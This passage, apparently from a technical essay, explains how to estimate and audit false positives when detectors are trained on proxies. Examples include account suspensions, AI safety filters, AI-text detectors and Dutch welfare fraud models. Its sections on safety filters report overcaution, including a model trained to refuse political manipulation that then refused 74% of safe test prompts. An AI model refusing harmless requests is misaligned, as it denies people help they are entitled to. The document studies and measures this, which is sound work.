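The formula assumes that the detector treats innocent and guilty cases alike if both satisfy the proxy or both fail it. Real detectors often use dozens of features, some of which may bear on the target directly. Suppose developers train a spam filter to recognise messages sent to more than 200 people, and let it read the text. Pill advertisements go to long lists more often than notices about snow, so the filter may score a pill advertisement higher even when both messages have 400 recipients. The score then carries information about the target beyond what the proxy provides, so the formula overstates the number of wrongful actions.

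The effect can be large. In the million-account example, suppose a new detector still flags 95% of the 900 targets that satisfy the proxy but only 20% of the 4,995 innocent accounts that do, while *f* stays at 0.1%. It acts on about 2,848 accounts, including the same 855 targets, so its precision is 30%, twice the ceiling for a detector that depends only on the proxy. Measured against the proxy, however, it scores much worse than before, flagging only 31% of the accounts that satisfy the proxy, with precision down from 85% to 65%. With *t* = 31%, the formula predicts 2,565 wrongful suspensions, but the actual number is 1,993.

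The score can also carry adverse information, meaning that among cases that satisfy the proxy, innocent ones tend to score higher than targets. This could happen if the people who run bots make each login look ordinary. Suppose the detector flags only half of the 900 targets but 95% of the 4,995 innocent accounts. Its measured *t* is 88%, and the formula predicts 5,396 wrongful suspensions, but the actual number is 5,739. Precision is about 7%.

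A model trained on arrests can pick up adverse information even when nobody is trying to manipulate it, as in the earlier example of the two policing districts. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a formula for the simple case in which neighbourhood affects arrests but not behaviour. Given a person's past arrests, the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour is −*αγδ*, where *α* is the effect of neighbourhood on arrests, *γ* is the effect of behaviour on arrests and *δ* measures how persistent behaviour is. The covariance is negative whenever all three are positive.

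Medical researchers face the same question when they evaluate a new test against an older test that makes mistakes. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the older test finds only half of the people with typhoid and never gives a positive result for anyone without it, while the new test finds 80%. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, comparing them gives the correct figure of 80%. If they tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to find 96%. This figure is too high because the comparison leaves out the patients the older test missed, whom the new test is also more likely to miss.

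Shared data can create this kind of dependence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses models that check X-rays for inflammation around the root of a tooth. Researchers often test these models against experts' labels for the same X-rays. Those labels are suitable if the target is a dark area in the image. If the target is the disease, both the model and the experts will miss inflammation that doesn't show up on the X-ray, and their agreement will make the model look better than it is.

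Correcting for an imperfect reference is difficult when its mistakes are related to the test's. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) used simulations to compare two established correction methods, and both performed poorly when the test and the reference were dependent. A designer who suspects dependence therefore needs to measure *t* and *f* separately for innocent cases. Using those rates instead of the overall ones makes *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f* exact without any assumption.

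### Learning from corrupted labels

Research on machine learning contains the same formula in a different setting. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, study what happens when a developer has corrupted labels instead of the correct ones. They describe the cases with a corrupted negative label as a mixture of truly positive and truly negative cases. In the same way, the non-target accounts are a mixture of accounts that satisfy the proxy, in proportion *q*, and accounts that don't. Calculating how often a detector flags such a mixture gives *f* + *q*(*t* − *f*). (The proxy takes the place of their correct label and the target takes the place of their corrupted one, because here the developer knows the error rates against the proxy and wants those against the target.)

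One of their results tells a developer which measurements against a proxy are safe to use for comparing detectors. The balanced error is the average of the false positive rate and the share of positive cases missed. In the notation used here,

balanced error against target = (*c* − *q*) × balanced error against proxy + (1 − *c* + *q*) ÷ 2.

In the original example, the balanced error is 2.55% against the proxy and 7.5% against the target. If *c* is greater than *q* and each detector depends on the target only through the same proxy, the detector with the lower error against the proxy also has the lower error against the target. A developer can then rank detectors correctly without knowing the value of either *c* or *q*. The same is true of AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

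The total number of errors doesn't have this property. Measured against the proxy, a perfect proxy detector makes no errors and a system that never acts makes 5,895. The order reverses when errors are measured against the target, where the proxy detector mak 5,095 errors and the system that never acts makes 1,000, all of them missed cases. Menon and colleagues prove that balanced error is essentially the only measure of its type that a developer can optimise without knowing anything about the corruption. However, balanced error gives equal weight to the error rates of two groups that may differ greatly in size, so it doesn't show how many innocent people the system will suspend.

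*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that labels are wrong at random, with one error rate for positive cases and another for negative cases. If the target is the correct label and the proxy is the noisy one, then innocent accounts that satisfy the proxy look just like other innocent accounts. The detector can't learn to pick them out, so training on the proxy teaches it about the target.

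Natarajan and colleagues show that the noise only moves the threshold. Someone who wants to minimise errors should act when the probability of the target is above 50%. An ideal model that minimises errors against the noisy labels will instead act when that probability is above

(½ − *q*) ÷ (*c* − *q*).

With *c* at 90% and *q* at 0.5%, this is about 55%. They also prove that weighting the two kinds of error differently can correct the shift, and that developers can choose the weights by testing several values, without knowing the noise rates in advance.

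Suppose a detector catches 95% of targets and flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, whether or not they satisfy the proxy. In the million-account example, it makes 950 correct suspensions and 999 wrongful ones, so its precision is 49%. Measured against the proxy, it seems to catch only 15% of cases, largely because the proxy is wrong about most of the accounts that satisfy it, and the detector rightly leaves those innocent accounts alone.

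To choose between these two assumptions, a designer can ask whether the innocent cases that satisfy the proxy share a pattern the detector can pick up. Clerks' random typing mistakes have no such pattern, so the noisy-label results apply. Schools that write to every parent do share a pattern, as do people who claim benefits between seasonal jobs. A detector trained on the proxy can learn to flag these groups, and it will flag them more reliably as it improves. Many real gaps contain both kinds of case. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the more general problem in which the chance of a wrong label varies from case to case.

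### A limit that needs no assumption

A detector's overall error rate against the target can differ from its overall error rate against the proxy by at most the rate at which the proxy and target disagree, because a decision can be correct by one standard and wrong by the other only when the two disagree. A designer can use this limit without knowing how the detector, proxy and target are related.

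In the original example, the proxy and target disagree on 5,095 accounts, or 0.51% of the total. Of these, 4,995 are innocent accounts that satisfy the proxy and 100 are targets that don't. The detector makes about 1,289 errors against the proxy, so it makes at most 6,384 errors against the target, the sum of the two numbers. It makes at least 3,806, because even if all 1,289 errors fell on accounts where the proxy is wrong, the detector would still match the proxy's wrong answer on the rest. The formula gives an estimate of 5,884.

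The same reasoning limits the number of false positives. The system wrongly suspends at most 5,989 accounts, which are the 994 it flags without the proxy plus all 4,995 innocent accounts that satisfy it. It wrongly suspends at least 5,594, because it acts on 6,594 accounts and only 1,000 targets exist. Precision must therefore be between 9% and 15%, whatever other information the score contains about the target. The range is narrow because this detector flags almost every account that satisfies the proxy, which leaves little room to select more targets or more innocent accounts from that group.

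The limit on the difference applies to errors as a share of all accounts, not to precision. The proxy and target disagree on only 0.51% of accounts, but precision is 72 percentage points lower against the target than against the proxy. This is because precision is a share of the 6,594 accounts the system acts on, and there are many disagreements relative to that number.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, also derive upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its mistakes are related to those of the person who labelled the test data. Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, bound the error that arises when a researcher compares how often a system acts on target cases in two groups of people but has to use a proxy to identify those cases. If the proxy's precision and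 its coverage of the target are both at least 1 − *γ* in each group, the measured difference between the groups is wrong by at most 2*γ*.

The bound is useful for an accurate proxy but not for the one in the example. Only 15% of the accounts that satisfy that proxy are targets, so *γ* is at least 85% and the bound is at least 170 percentage points, while the largest possible error is 200. Prost and colleagues found that errors in their simulations reached the worst-case bounds when the data were unrestricted, but were much smaller under even weak assumptions about how the variables were related.

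## Measuring the gap on real cases

An audit of cases from the live system can show how many of its actions were wrong and estimate the mismatch rate, *q*.

### Auditing the actions

The audit starts with a random sample of the cases the system acted on, not the cases that people complained about or that an analyst found interesting. Reviewers then use the written statement of the target to decide whether it was present in each case. They shouldn't see the score, because a reviewer who knows that an account scored 0.98 is likely to look for something wrong with it. Mixing in some cases the system didn't act on stops reviewers from assuming that everything they see was flagged.

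Suppose the service with a million accounts reviews 400 of its 6,594 suspensions and finds 52 real targets. The estimated precision is 52 ÷ 400, or 13%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 10% to 17%. This means that between about 5,500 and 5,930 of all the suspensions were wrongful. The team would have to review about four times as many cases to halve the width of the interval.

Reviewers can also record whether each case satisfied the proxy, which shows what needs fixing. In the example, about 288 of the 348 wrongful suspensions in the sample would involve accounts that satisfied the proxy, so those errors come from the gap, while the other 60 come from detector errors.

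Estimating *q* itself requires a slightly different sample, because the detector misses some innocent accounts that satisfy the proxy. If the team can work out afterwards that 5,895 accounts satisfied the proxy, it can review 400 of them. If 339 of those are innocent, that would suggest that about 4,996 innocent accounts satisfied the proxy across the whole service. Dividing by the total of 999,000 innocent accounts gives a *q* of 0.5%.

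### Giving reviewers different evidence

An audit fails if the reviewers just judge the proxy again. In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) examined a score meant to find pairs of answers in which only one of two language models had refused. The score measured how differently the two answers began. They first compared it with a keyword rule that looked for refusal phrases in the same 50 opening characters, and the AUC was 0.985, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Against judgments of the complete answers, the AUC was 0.592. The keyword rule had flagged 13 pairs as disagreements, but in 11 of them both models had refused. One model tended to open with a stock phrase about its thinking process and refuse later.

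Weon and Kang warn that people disagree about what counts as a refusal, and that this result changes with the labels. Their better evidence comes from factual questions, where the target was a correct answer. They changed only how much text the score and the proxy rule both read. At 50 characters, the score's AUC was 0.184 higher against the proxy than against correctness, and the score separated correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. From 120 characters onwards, the difference in AUC was at most 0.045. A team that checked only the proxy would have preferred the 50-character version because it agreed with the proxy most.

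Reviewers need evidence that the detector did not use. For a suspended account, that could mean contacting the owner rather than rereading the login records that triggered the suspension.

### Auditing the cases left alone

The million-account system misses 145 of its 1,000 targets, or about one in every 6,850 of the 993,406 accounts it leaves untouched. A random sample of 400 untouched accounts has a 94% chance of containing none of them. If reviewers find none, the upper 95% limit on the rate is roughly 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%. That would allow for about 7,450 missed targets, more than seven times the number of targets that exist. To find 52 missed targets, as in the audit of suspensions, the team would have to review about 356,000 accounts.

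The false positive rate doesn't depend much on this sample. Its numerator comes from the audit of suspensions, and its denominator is the number of innocent accounts, which is close to a million whether the system missed 145 targets or 7,450. The team can therefore use the 400 reviewed suspensions to estimate that the false positive rate is between about 0.55% and 0.59%. It needs the untouched cases mainly to learn how many targets the system misses.

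A team can save work by sampling suspicious-looking untouched accounts more heavily and weighting the results. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring untouched accounts include the 45 missed targets that satisfy the proxy. A random sample of 2,000 of these accounts would contain about nine targets, and since each reviewed account stands for five, the estimate would be 45. The other 100 missed targets don't satisfy the proxy, so they are probably among the 983,406 accounts with lower scores. A sample of 2,000 from that group would most likely contain none of them. A team that searched only near the threshold would therefore estimate 45 missed targets instead of the actual 145.

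*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework and software package that Meta uses to check proxies against slower or costlier measurements. It distinguishes known weights, which follow from a sampling plan and are correct by construction, from weights estimated from the data because nobody knows exactly how cases entered the sample. Estimated weights may be wrong, and they become unstable when the sample differs greatly from the population.

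An existing review queue often overrepresents flagged content. Weighting can correct a moderate imbalance, but it can't account for kinds of cases that never enter the queue. Darmon and colleagues' software marks a severe mismatch as unreliable and recommends collecting new labels or drawing conclusions about a narrower population. In two of the six applications at Meta they describe, the checks led teams to reject every candidate proxy.

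### Correcting a count for known errors

A count of flagged cases includes false positives and leaves out missed targets. If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the count with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Let *a* be the share of cases flagged, *s* the share of target cases flagged, *r* the false positive rate and *b* the unknown base rate. The flagged cases consist of targets and non-targets, so

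*a* = *bs* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

Solving for *b* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*b* = (*a* − *r*) ÷ (*s* − *r*).

The million-account system flags 6,594 accounts, or 0.6594%. It catches 85.5% of targets and has a false positive rate of 0.5745%. With these rates, the formula gives a base rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 targets, far fewer than the number of accounts flagged.

The error rates must be measured against the target. A developer who used the detector's rates against the proxy, 95% and 0.1%, would estimate 0.59%, or 5,895 accounts. That is the correct number of accounts that satisfy the proxy, but almost six times the number of targets. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in these rates when the target is rare. If the team believed the false positive rate was 0.55%, the estimate would rise to about 1,290 targets.

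The same formula corrects for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90% of real targets and mistake 5% of innocent accounts for targets. The 13% precision from the audit then becomes (13% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 9.4%. The interval shifts to about 6% to 14%, and it should be even wider if the reviewers' error rates are estimates.

Even careful reviewers may not be accurate enough to estimate how many targets remain among untouched accounts. If they wrongly identify one innocent account in 1,000 as a target, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten such mistakes and only one or two real missed targets. If they happen to identify only eight accounts, subtracting the ten expected mistakes gives a negative estimate. Auditors usually report this as zero, which means only that the audit could not measure anything so rare. A second, more thorough review of the identified accounts would help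 more.

### When reviewers disagree

Suppose two reviewers examine each of the 400 suspensions. They agree that 44 accounts are targets and 336 are innocent, but disagree about the other 20. A third reviewer decides that eight of the 20 are targets, bringing the total to 52. The 13% precision then depends partly on one person's judgment. It would be 11% if all 20 were counted as innocent and 16% if all were counted as targets. Sampling error widens the range to about 8% to 20%, which the team can report alongside the 13%.

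The share of cases on which reviewers agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common. Two people who each picked 13% of accounts at random would agree on 77% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this, giving 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) had two people check the reasoning of an AI safety filter called Arbiter on 200 prompts. They agreed 95.5% of the time about whether the reasoning had the required structure. Both said yes in about 85% of cases, so kappa was lower, at 0.83. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't prove that the reviewers were right, because they could both make the same mistake.

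When reviewers disagree about a case, the next step depends on the reason. If they lack facts, such as who was using an account, the team can look for more evidence or record the case as unknown. If they agree on the facts, the target is defined too vaguely, and the team has to rewrite the definition before counting again.

Researchers often remove the cases that annotators disagree about. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested safety filters on PHTest, a collection of prompts that look harmful but are not. They kept only the prompts that annotators had labelled harmless and left out those labelled controversial. This makes errors easier to count, but it removes the prompts on which a filter's decisions would be hardest to judge.

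*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote of three language models to label its test prompts. People reviewed a label only if no model in the majority had quoted verifiable evidence from the text. Labels decided by two votes to one were therefore usually accepted without human review, and the final error rates do not show how many votes were two to one.

### Why successful appeals understate error

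Successful appeals can greatly understate the error rate, though companies may be tempted to use them as a measure because they already have the records. In the million-account example, 5,739 suspensions are wrongful, or 87% of the total. If 20% of the wrongly suspended owners appeal, and half of those roughly 1,148 appeals succeed, the company overturns about 574 suspensions, or 8.7% of the total.

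The share of suspensions overturned equals the share that were wrong, times the share of wronged owners who appeal, times the share of those appeals that succeed (87% × 20% × 50% = 8.7%). A company could halve this figure by making the appeal form harder to find, without preventing any wrongful suspensions. Making appeals easier would raise the figure and make the system look worse.

The success rate of appeals doesn't measure error either. If 20% of the rightly suspended owners also appeal and all of them lose, the company receives about 1,319 appeals and upholds 44% of them. That rate depends on who appeals and how well the company handles the appeals. Google, for instance, rejected Raya Games's appeals before it reinstated every account.

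Some wrongful actions leave no record. When a chatbot blocks a harmless question, the user will probably rephrase it or give up, and many systems offer no appeal. Appeals help find individual mistakes and spot new patterns, but measuring how common the mistakes are requires a random audit.

### Four figures that are easy to confuse

At least four figures could be called the million-account system's error rate. For the last row, suppose a team tests the system on 200 innocent accounts chosen because they all satisfy the proxy.

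| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all accounts suspended | 6,594 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.66% |
| False positive rate | 5,739 ÷ 999,000 | 0.57% |
| Share of suspensions that were wrong | 5,739 ÷ 6,594 | 87% |
| Error rate on the difficult test set | 190 ÷ 200 | 95% |

The share of accounts suspended includes correct suspensions, so it isn't really an error rate. Anthropic has published similar figures on the share of live traffic its safety classifiers refuse. These figures give an upper limit on how many harmless requests the classifiers blocked, but don't show what share of the refusals were mistaken.

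Meta published two of the four figures in a January 2025 post, *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. It said that the content it removed in December 2024 made up less than 1% of what people produced each day, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. By these figures, Meta wrongly removed fewer than two of every 1,000 pieces of content, even though 10% to 20% of its removals were wrong. The post gives the share of mistaken removals as an estimate, without a sample size or an interval.

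Meta's regular enforcement reports have also included how much removed content the company later restored, with or without an appeal. This figure covers only corrected mistakes, so it omits any that nobody noticed. Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report how often they reverse decisions after complaints, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. It does not say how to calculate the error rate, so readers comparing two platforms have to check whether each rate came from a random audit or from appeals, and what the number of errors was divided by.

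### Test sets of alarming but harmless prompts

Developers often test AI safety filters on sets of prompts written to provoke false positives. Such prompts are uncommon in ordinary traffic, so a random sample might contain too few to show how a filter handles them.

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with words or topics that people associate with harm, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a school test. It also contains unsafe prompts for comparison. OR-Bench does the same on a larger scale with automatically generated prompts that seem toxic but are benign. NotInject tests filters that detect prompt injection, which is text designed to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. Its prompts are harmless but contain one, two or three words typical of such attacks.

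Arbiter, a filter built by Islam and colleagues, writes out the strongest harmless and harmful interpretations of a prompt before choosing between them. It wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (4.8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports 4.0% for the same team's faster successor and describes this as an improvement. The difference is two prompts, which is far too small to show that the new filter is better.

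Lek and colleagues found that several filters made more mistakes on NotInject as the number of trigger words increased. The reported percentages imply 113 prompts in each group.

| Filter | False positives, 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The increase for Granite, from 1.8% to 10.6%, is large enough to take seriously. The counts for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard also rise, but by only a few prompts. LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own filter, made no mistakes on 339 prompts, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.9% on prompts of this kind. But on PHTest it wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless prompts, and WildGuard flagged 23%, compared with less than 3% for WildGuard in every NotInject group.

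Large changes on these tests can reveal real damage. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to refuse requests for political manipulation. In one version, the average rate of unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26% to 0.14%, but refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74% (from 5 prompts to 185), far more than chance could explain. The rate of unsafe answers alone would not have shown this damage.

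The team also wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic, one that a model should refuse and one that it should answer. Training on such pairs cut wrongful refusals from 33% to 4% on 1,539 held-out pairs, while correct refusals fell from 92% to 88%. Any developer can build a similar test from pairs of cases that fall just on either side of the boundary in their own policy.

### Why these tests do not predict ordinary errors

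The formula *f* + *q*(*t* − *f*) explains why a result on XSTest doesn't carry over to live traffic. Whoever writes a test set determines *q* by choosing the harmless cases. If half of the innocent accounts in a test satisfy the proxy, the million-account system will wrongly flag about 48% of all the innocent accounts in that test, compared with 0.57% on the live service. The test could also be too easy. A filter may recognise every harmless use of "kill" in XSTest and still block nurses' questions about overdoses.

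Precision carries over even less well, because it also depends on how many unsafe prompts the test contains. Islam and colleagues tested one version of Arbiter on five data sets. The last column below is calculated from their reported rates.

| Test set | False positive rate | Precision | Implied share of unsafe prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XSTest | 4.8% | 94% | 44% |
| ToxicChat | 5.2% | 56% | 7% |
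| WildGuardMix | 6.2% | 92% | 44% |
| WildJailbreak | 7.6% | 99% | 90% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 38.5% | 74% | 54% |

Arbiter had almost the same false positive rate on XSTest and ToxicChat, yet 6% of its flags were wrong on XSTest and 44% on ToxicChat. Its precision was highest on WildJailbreak because nine in ten prompts there were unsafe, even though its false positive rate was higher than on the other two.

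The high false positive rate on AEGIS2.0 may partly reflect a different definition of "unsafe". A filter can seem inaccurate when its training labels follow a different policy from the test labels. This version of Arbiter was trained on WildGuardMix, and another version trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged only 13.5% of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0.

*TRACE* comes closer to ordinary use because it takes its safe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. On the *TRACE* prompts, the filter PolyGuard-8B had a false positive rate of 9.1% and missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts. If those rates held on a service where one prompt in 1,000 was unsafe, only about 1% of the prompts it blocked would be unsafe. But Wu and colleagues used only conversations that WildChat's creators had already labelled safe. This excluded harmless conversations mislabelled as unsafe, which may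 be the hardest for filters to classify.

Even the ranking of filters can change between studies. Wu and colleagues found that the ShieldGemma filters wrongly blocked a lot of safe content. Lek and colleagues found that two of the three ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of PHTest prompts, fewer than any other filter they tested. The teams used different prompts and may also have run the models differently. A company choosing a filter should therefore test each candidate on a random sample of its own traffic, with its own threshold.

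### When the action hides the truth

An audit works only if reviewers can find out whether the target was present, and the action may prevent this. They can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, or what a user would have done with the answer to a chemistry question that a chatbot blocked. Reviewers can judge whether the question looks dangerous, but that is only another proxy if the target is the user's intention.

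Before launch, a team can run the detector without acting on its flags, record which cases it would have blocked, and see how they turn out. After launch, the system can let a small random share of flagged cases through and observe the outcome. A mail service might deliver one in 100 flagged messages and check whether recipients mark them as spam. Because the selection is random, these messages represent all flagged messages. Letting flagged cases through is reasonable for advertising, but not for instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

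Differences between decision-makers sometimes provide similar evidence. Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges at random. The lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 12% of those commit another crime. The strict judge releases 70%, and 10% of those do. Out of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge releases 20 more people, and 10.8 reoffend instead of 7. About 3.8 of the additional 20 people, or 19%, therefore reoffend, and the strict judge would have detained the other 81% unnecessarily. This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, and it doesn't cover the 10% whom both judges detain.

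When nobody can observe the outcome, the team can only state a range. If a court detains 300 people, the number who would not have reoffended could be from zero to 300. If other evidence suggests that between 10% and 40% would have reoffended, the range narrows to between 180 and 270. Those limits depend on the assumption about reoffending, and reviewing more of the same files would not make them more certain.

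## Checking whether the errors fall on particular groups

A service can apply one detector and one threshold to everybody and still suspend innocent people in one group far more often than in others, because *q* can differ between groups. In the million-account example, 0.5% of innocent accounts satisfy the proxy, unusual activity. Suppose the figure is 2% for people who travel constantly and log in from new places. With the same *t* of 95% and *f* of 0.1%, their false positive rate is

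0.1% + 2% × (95% − 0.1%) = 2.0%,

about 3.5 times the 0.57% for the service as a whole.

The overall figures don't show this. If travellers hold a tenth of the accounts and *q* is 0.33% for everyone else, the overall *q* is still 0.5%. The service makes the same 5,739 wrongful suspensions as before, but about 1,996 of them, more than a third, now affect travellers.

A better detector would slightly widen the disparity. The difference between two groups' false positive rates equals the difference between their values of *q*, multiplied by (*t* − *f*), and *t* − *f* grows as the detector improves. With a perfect detector of the proxy, travellers would have a false positive rate of 2%, compared with 0.5% overall.

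### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools and publishers use detectors to find text that a language model wrote. Nothing in a finished essay records who wrote it, so many detectors use the predictability of the wording as a proxy. A language model can assign a probability to each word given the words before it. Perplexity, the usual measure, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a text in which every word had a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, which gives their text low perplexity, but people who write with a small vocabulary or in a set form also produce such text.

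*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provided the first prominent evidence of a disparity. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, so a school that ran all seven and acted on any flag would have accused almost all the TOEFL writers.

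The two sets of essays differed in the writers' age and the task, as well as the writers' first language. A second experiment avoided that problem by changing the wording of the same essays. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

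### Whether the disparity persists

The disparity is smaller and less consistent in later tests. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 public detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, 10,664 of whom were still learning English. Most of the detectors flagged the learners' essays more often. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of learner status from the effects of gender, race, economic status, essay length and perplexity. They counted an effect as meaningful if it was statistically significant and contributed more than 5% of the regression's prediction. Learner status met both conditions for four detectors. The table shows those four and the three detectors that were best at telling human essays from AI essays in a separate test.

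| Detector | AUC | Contribution of learner status |
|---|---:|---:|
| Desklib | 0.994 | 0.04% |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | 0.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | 0.5% |
| BiScope (Essay) | 0.805 | 5.3% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | 6.5% |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 0.477 | 79% |
| Zippy | 0.262 | 15% |

The disparity was largest in detectors too inaccurate to use, two of which did worse than chance. However, the regression may understate the disparity. If detectors flag learners because their wording is predictable, adjusting for perplexity removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

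The false positive rate depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on documents that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service. On documents from before ChatGPT, Binoculars flagged 0.0%, Fast-DetectGPT 25% and a detector called Log-rank 100%. The extreme rates arose partly because the researchers rescaled every detector's score and used the same threshold of 0.5. They had no documents by native speakers, so they could not measure a disparity directly.

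The effect of sounding more like a native speaker depends on the detector. Corrections by native-speaking editors cut the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different changes, in the same directions.

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that the people most at risk are now native speakers who write formal prose. A detector he trained flagged 70% of formal student essays at its default threshold, and a public one flagged 56% at a threshold that nominally gave 1% false positives. The detectors separated non-native essays from AI text much more easily. Correcting the grammar of a non-native essay raised its score by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. He thinks this happens because many detectors measure how likely a language model is to produce the wording but not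 how likely a person is to write it, and polished formal writing is likely from both. The paper is a single-author preprint that relies heavily on his own detectors, but its results fit the mixed effects of editing that Park and colleagues found.

Other groups may also have a higher *q*. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference remained after they cut longer posts to 300 words. The difference is small, though, and results from a detector this old are weak evidence about current products.

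For commercial detectors, the figures by language group come mostly from the companies. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on non-native English and 0.01% overall. For its competitor Turnitin, it reports 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers on texts of at least 300 words. An independent test by Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much AI text. This supports Pangram's low overall rate, but the rate for a particular group could still be much higher.

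A disparity can also arise when one group uses AI more than another in ways the rules permit. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes an experiment in which detectors flagged 75% to 85% of letters to a medical journal after AI had polished them for readability, regardless of the authors' language background. Suppose a journal allows polishing, and 60% of non-native authors and 20% of native authors use it. A detector that flags 80% of polished letters and no others then has a false positive rate of 48% for non-native authors and 16% for native authors, even though it flags polished letters at the same rate in both groups. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that commercial detectors also flagged many lightly edited abstracts, with rates of 64% to 80% for Pangram and 38% to 49%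 for GPTZero.

The large disparity seen in 2023 therefore persists in some weak public detectors, but not in the most accurate ones that Stowe and colleagues tested. A school that buys a good detector should worry more about students who use AI for permitted editing or translation.

### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a missing signature. Officials chose which applications to check using a risk-scoring model that included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An innocent parent who wasn't Dutch could therefore get a higher score than a Dutch parent with an identical claim. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in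 January 2021.

Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the result, using figures the city calculated for the journalists. None of the model's 15 features stated an applicant's nationality, ethnic background or gender. The city trained the model on past investigations, in which staff had decided, partly by subjective judgment, whether an application was "investigation worthy".

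Before using the model on real cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts examine the ones it flagged. People without Dutch nationality fared worse on some measures and better on another.

| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
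| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The disparity looks smaller on that measure than on the false positive rate. Non-Dutch applicants as a whole were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but the ratio was 1.7 among applicants with nothing to investigate. The measures differ because a larger share of non-Dutch applications counted as worthy of investigation, so a smaller share of them could be wrongly flagged.

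To correct the model, the city gave less weight to training cases from people with non-Western nationalities if the applications were worth investigating, and more weight if they were not. When the city tested the new model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags.

The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. In this pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model was also meant to reduce the number of investigations and raise the share that found problems. Instead, the number rose, and the share was about the same as when staff chose the cases. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

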